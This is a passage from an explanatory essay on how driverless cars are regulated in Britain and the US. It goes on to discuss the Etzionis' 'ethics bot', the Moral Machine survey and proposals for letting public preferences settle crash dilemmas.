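The standard is much less useful to a planner, which needs distances and speeds, or examples to learn from. Lawyers have also found the wording loose. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their firm's objection that being "considerate around" pedestrians sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to express. The trade body techUK supports the standard and the use of behaviours instead of targets, but also asks for further guidance.

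With a list of rules, a company knows when it has met the requirements, and an outsider can identify the rule a car broke. Britain is using both a list and a general standard. Its first draft principle requires cars to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and the general standard has to cover whatever the Code omits.

Common sense is also a problem when testing whether a car meets the standard. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess cars. A human driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and it can be that short because the examiner assumes the learner has common sense. She doesn't check whether the learner would drive off with someone under the wheels or honk at empty cars at four in the morning, but a self-driving car could drive perfectly for 40 minutes and still do either.

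The standard also applies only to driving. The Act defines control of a vehicle as control of its motion, so a taxi that drove faultlessly to a parked car and siphoned fuel from its tank might still pass the self-driving test.

### American rules on traffic violations

The United States has no federal highway code for driverless cars because the states write traffic law. NHTSA seeks recalls over driving behavior such as Tesla's rolling stops and requires companies to report certain crashes. But a car that runs a red light without hitting anything doesn't trigger a crash report.

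For years, when a driverless car broke a traffic law in California, police had no driver to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, found no driver, and let it go after contacting the company. Under a state law in force since July 2026, officers can instead send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no fine, but it can alert the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits and can restrict or suspend a company's operations.

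California's 2018 regulations required companies to certify that a driverless car was designed to obey the state's traffic law except when breaking it was necessary to make people safer. That exception would let a car cross a double yellow line to avoid a fallen cyclist. But it leaves the company to decide what "necessary" means, and crossing the line to pass a stalled vehicle doesn't clearly qualify.

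Britain's Act is stricter on paper. It tolerates a low risk of infractions, but a single infraction allows the minister to suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. Doing so every time would soon leave no self-driving cars on the road, so in practice someone will have to decide which violations matter.

### The Etzionis' argument

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued in 2017 that cars need very little ethics of their own. They said societies put their values into practice mainly through laws and personal choices. Speeding, running red lights and leaving the scene of a crash are moral matters, but neither drivers nor cars are entitled to decide them for themselves. In the Etzionis' view, the owner decides whatever the law leaves open.

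Owners could express their preferences through settings, but the Etzionis cite research showing that most people never change the defaults. They propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers an owner's values from their behavior. If an owner buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives money to an environmental group, the bot would set the car to choose cleaner fuel and switch off its engine at stops. A second program would detect and correct bad habits, such as speeding learned from the surrounding traffic. For the very rare crashes that neither law nor preferences cover, the Etzionis would let chance decide who is harmed and have no-fault insurance pay.

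They are right about much of ordinary driving. Nobody wants a car to consider whether the speed limit is just. They also respond to the worry that an owner might have vicious preferences by arguing that society leaves to individuals only the choices it has judged not truly harmful.

That answer assumes that lawmakers have considered the choice, but often they haven't, because no human driver ever made it necessary. No legislature, for example, has considered whether a taxi may charge itself from a café's outdoor socket. Laws also differ in which wrongs they cover. The Etzionis note that France requires people to help a stranded motorist, while the United States only encourages it. A car that obeyed the law and its owner could therefore drive past an injured man in the United States but have to stop for an equally injured man in France.

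Even where a law exists, it relies on a human reader who knows what "dense traffic" looks like and can tell that a police officer's wave overrides a red light. The law of theft depends on dishonesty, and a self-driving taxi can't be dishonest. The Etzionis accept that a give-way sign is less exact than a stop sign, and suggest that programmers could make the car wait until other vehicles are at least five car lengths away. That may well work, but it means the programmer writes the rule.

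Owners' preferences are a weak guide to how a taxi should drive, because the owner of a Waymo is a company and the passengers change several times an hour. In a private car, an owner's preference for following closely puts the people in front at risk without their consent. Habits are also poor evidence of values, since a man who speeds every morning may wish he got up early enough not to need to.

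Leaving rare crashes to chance can also lead to more deaths. A car that must hit either one person or five will kill three people on average if it picks at random, but only one if it always hits the one. The German commission thought that reducing the number of injuries might be justifiable, and many people would agree, although Gerdes's duty of care would rule out the comparison if the one person wasn't involved.

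### Forty million answers about who should die

The largest attempt to ask the public how a driverless car should choose is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in 2016. Visitors saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose between two outcomes, such as hitting an elderly man or swerving into a girl. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The site had collected about 40 million responses by December 2018, according to Awad and colleagues.

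The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also leaned towards sparing people of higher status. Answers differed by region, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Respondents were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, so the totals don't represent any country's population.

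A car that followed these preferences would break German law, which bars weighting by personal characteristics. Germany's position seems better, because many people's preference for sparing an executive over a homeless man reflects prejudice and gives engineers no reason to program cars to consider social status. The survey may also exaggerate such preferences, because visitors had to choose one group or the other. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people chose to treat everyone equally when given that option.

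It can also be unclear which preference to follow. In experiments that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues published in 2016, most participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but they wanted their own car to protect them. Manufacturers mainly hear what people want as customers, which differs from the rule they favour as citizens.

### Letting the public break ties

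Awad and colleagues propose that experts choose which factors may count, and that the public decide only where the experts can't agree. The researchers think people are reluctant to accept an authority's orders on matters of life and death, and that a public vote at least produces a decision when each side is defensible. They want experts to screen the questions because majorities can oppress minorities.

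In one method, people choose between the options in a set of dilemmas, and a program looks for a rule that fits the majority's choices. In one dilemma, the car can continue and kill two men who are crossing legally, or swerve and kill a woman who is crossing illegally. Each option gets a score for every factor. On legality, swerving scores 2 because it spares two people who are obeying the law, and continuing scores −1 because it spares one who isn't. The majority preferred to swerve, which scored 3 higher on legality. The program calculates such differences for all the dilemmas and searches for minimum values for them that every preferred option reaches and no rejected option does.

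One study derived a policy from about 1,200 people's answers to 16 Moral Machine dilemmas. In every dilemma, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally, so the policy in plain words was to spare people crossing legally over those crossing illegally. But the rule the program produced for software also contains conditions on how many women, men and young people each option spares. These conditions were unnecessary, since legality alone predicts all 16 results, and a German engineer would have to delete them.

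Even the plain version of a rule favoring people who cross legally is troubling. Like the Munich planner's deduction for responsibility, it would have counted against Elaine Herzberg, and it would count against a child who ran after a ball. The experts could exclude legality from the permitted factors, but they would then have settled the question before the public saw it. Awad and colleagues concede that the choice of factors is debatable and often biased, and suggest that citizens might help choose them.

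They also stress that a majority vote should govern only a tiny number of situations. Public opinion could be more useful on everyday questions, such as how much extra risk passengers should accept to protect people outside the car, or whether a car may edge through a crowd. The British consultation on edging had far fewer respondents than the Moral Machine, but many of them gave reasons, which engineers can use and which a vote count would not have shown.
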